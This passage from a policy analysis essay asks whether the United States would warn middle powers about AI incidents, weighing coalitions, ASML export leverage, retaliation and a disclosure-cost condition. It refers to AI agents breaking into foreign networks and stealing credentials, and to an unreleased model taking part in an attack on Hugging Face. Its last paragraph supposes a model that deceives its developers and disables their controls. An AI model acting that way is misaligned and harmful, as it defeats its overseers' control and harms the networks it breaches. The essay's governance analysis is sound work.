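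### Keeping the option of turning to China

Forethought thinks middle powers have more leverage than Leicht does, because the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China. It advises them to support American foreign policy, host data centres, invest in AI companies and use AI widely, so that the United States would lose more by cutting them off. It also advises them to be prepared to side with China if Washington denies them the AI they need for national security. Ultimately, they would have to threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. Forethought concedes that this is far outside what governments would currently consider.

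A threat to turn to China is weak in ASML's case, because the Dutch government can't simply redirect sales there if American law covers any machine with an American component. A threat to stop using an American model after a concealed incident is more believable, because a country could replace some American services with downloadable Chinese models without Beijing's permission.

Forethought's strategy is designed to secure access to AI and works less well for warnings. A warning contains information that Washington doesn't want China to have. The more credibly an ally prepares to side with China, the more reason American officials have to withhold that information. The strategy might raise B in the condition for warning, because Washington would have more to lose by angering the ally, but it would also raise C. A country that wanted warnings from Washington would do better to keep alternative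 suppliers for its commercial purchases while making clear that its security services would protect American secrets.

### A warning asks for less than a halt

Most of the sceptics' evidence concerns large demands. Washington wanted the Netherlands to give up sales in ASML's fastest-growing market. Conjecture and ControlAI want both superpowers to abandon the most valuable technology they might ever build. An incident warning is a smaller demand, since it can consist of a few network addresses, some dates and a list of stolen credentials.

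Leicht himself thinks small demands are more likely to succeed. His frontier project would need about 3 million advanced American chips, and he suggests protecting the supply with a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked the chips, the coalition would restrict EUV machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips. He thinks this has some chance of working because the United States would only have to keep selling, and Nvidia, which makes the chips, would lobby for that. He still calls it a highly risky bet. Giving warnings would demand less of American industry than selling chips, but it would require an admission of fault.

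This reply works best against the claim that coalitions fall apart. Washington has little reason to spend billions of dollars breaking up a group that wants only prompt notice, and the members risk less by staying. If each of the six countries in the earlier example had a 95% chance of holding out instead of 85%, the chance that all six would hold out would be 74%.

Some coalitions also don't need every member. An embargo can fail when one supplier leaves, but when a country leaves a group that shares data about intrusions, the group loses only that country's data. In the earlier example of ten victims pooling what they find, losing one would lower the chance of tracing an agent only from about 65% to 61%. Washington would gain little unless it persuaded most of the group to leave.

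A modest request also weakens the argument about retaliation, because a trade war would be a disproportionate response to a request for network addresses. It helps less with the gravest incidents. A notice that omits all details of the model might reduce the disclosure cost in the table's third row from 40 to 30, just below the 31 on the other side, and the state would then warn. But rivals may be able to infer the missing details. If only one laboratory has a model that could have broken into a particular network, a list of addresses is enough to reveal what that model can do.

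### Offers provoke less retaliation than threats

Former American officials interviewed about ASML didn't fear Dutch threats, but they held back because they valued voluntary cooperation. The Dutch therefore had some influence as an ally that they didn't have as the owner of a chokepoint. However, several of those officials now think they should have pushed harder or sooner, and the current US administration is more transactional than Biden's. An ally today would be unwise to rely on goodwill without offering something specific.

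The retaliation argument applies mainly to offers that involve taking something away. If the EU suspended regulatory recognition after a concealed incident, Washington could treat that as an attack on American companies and respond with tariffs. Leicht told Reed that Washington could also cut intelligence cooperation or weaken its support for European security, and that no clever AI policy would prevent this. Brookings expects similar pressure on a middle-power coalition, including tighter conditions on advanced chips, and advises such countries not to use their supply positions as leverage.

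Fast help with containment and secure handling of secrets carry much less risk of retaliation. A frontier state that gives no warning doesn't receive them, so it has no loss to retaliate over. The reply therefore works against the retaliation argument for these offers, but not for fines, bans or suspended agreements.

A government can make some penalties less provocative by agreeing them beforehand. Chatham House recommends that countries that rely on one superpower sign bilateral agreements listing each side's obligations and the conditions for suspending them. An agreement on data centres or energy could include a duty to report incidents. If the host country later suspended part of the deal over a breach of that duty, it would be applying a term Washington had accepted, although a determined administration could still retaliate.

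Information may also be a better offer than the supply itself. In July 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that one of its EUV machines might have reached China. ASML denied it and said it could account for every installed machine through data the machines send back. Washington clearly cares where these machines are, so the Dutch could offer to share more of what ASML knows, if the company and its customers agreed, without threatening to stop deliveries.

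### Many incidents are embarrassing but not strategic

Admitting that an agent had read aggregate Medicare statistics, or that others had left hints on a German wiki, could embarrass OpenAI and perhaps lead to a fine, but would hardly change the balance of power between the United States and China. The sceptics' first argument fails for incidents like these, because disclosing them does little enough harm for ordinary offers to matter.

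The attack on Hugging Face is harder for the sceptics to explain. An unreleased model took part, yet OpenAI admitted its role within about a day of finding the evidence. So a developer will sometimes disclose an incident involving a valuable system. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and the model was a company's research prototype. A government might not have disclosed the same incident if it had involved a military model.

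Warnings about minor incidents also prevent the least harm. Regular notices about such incidents would give officials practice and show them which foreign contacts respond. That would speed up a warning about a grave incident, but the frontier state's secrets would be just as valuable.

### Secrets that may come out anyway

A state protects nothing by staying silent if its rivals will learn the same facts from someone else. This is the best reply to the argument about the gravest incidents, because it applies to the secrets themselves. In the table's third row, the state conceals the incident because it puts the chance of discovery at 0.5. It would warn if it put that chance above about 0.71. At 0.8, for example, the left side of the condition rises from 31 to 43.6, above the disclosure cost of 40.

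A state can lose secrets whether it warns or stays silent. Let S be the value of the secrets that either a warning or a discovery would expose, and p the chance of discovery if the state stays silent. The state loses S for certain by warning and pS on average by staying silent, so warning adds only (1 − p)S to its expected loss. If S is 30, that is 15 when p is 0.5 and 6 when p is 0.8.

The calculation leaves out time. A secret that comes out in six months may be worth much less by then, because the laboratory has trained a better model or repaired the flaw. A state might therefore stay silent even if it were sure that others would eventually find out. Others may also discover only part of the secret. If a hospital traces an intruder to an American laboratory but learns nothing about how the model works, staying silent has still protected most of the secret.

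An incident that spreads abroad is hard to hide for long, since each new victim has its own records and may tell others. But if an unreleased model deceives its developers and disables some of their controls without escaping the laboratory, no foreign network has any trace of it, and no one abroad can help contain it. With A and p both close to zero, the condition reduces to 0 > C, and neither trade benefits nor the threat of losing them would make the state warn. A non-frontier state could learn of such a failure only if it already had its own testers inside the laboratory, a developer willing to tell it, or a whistleblower.
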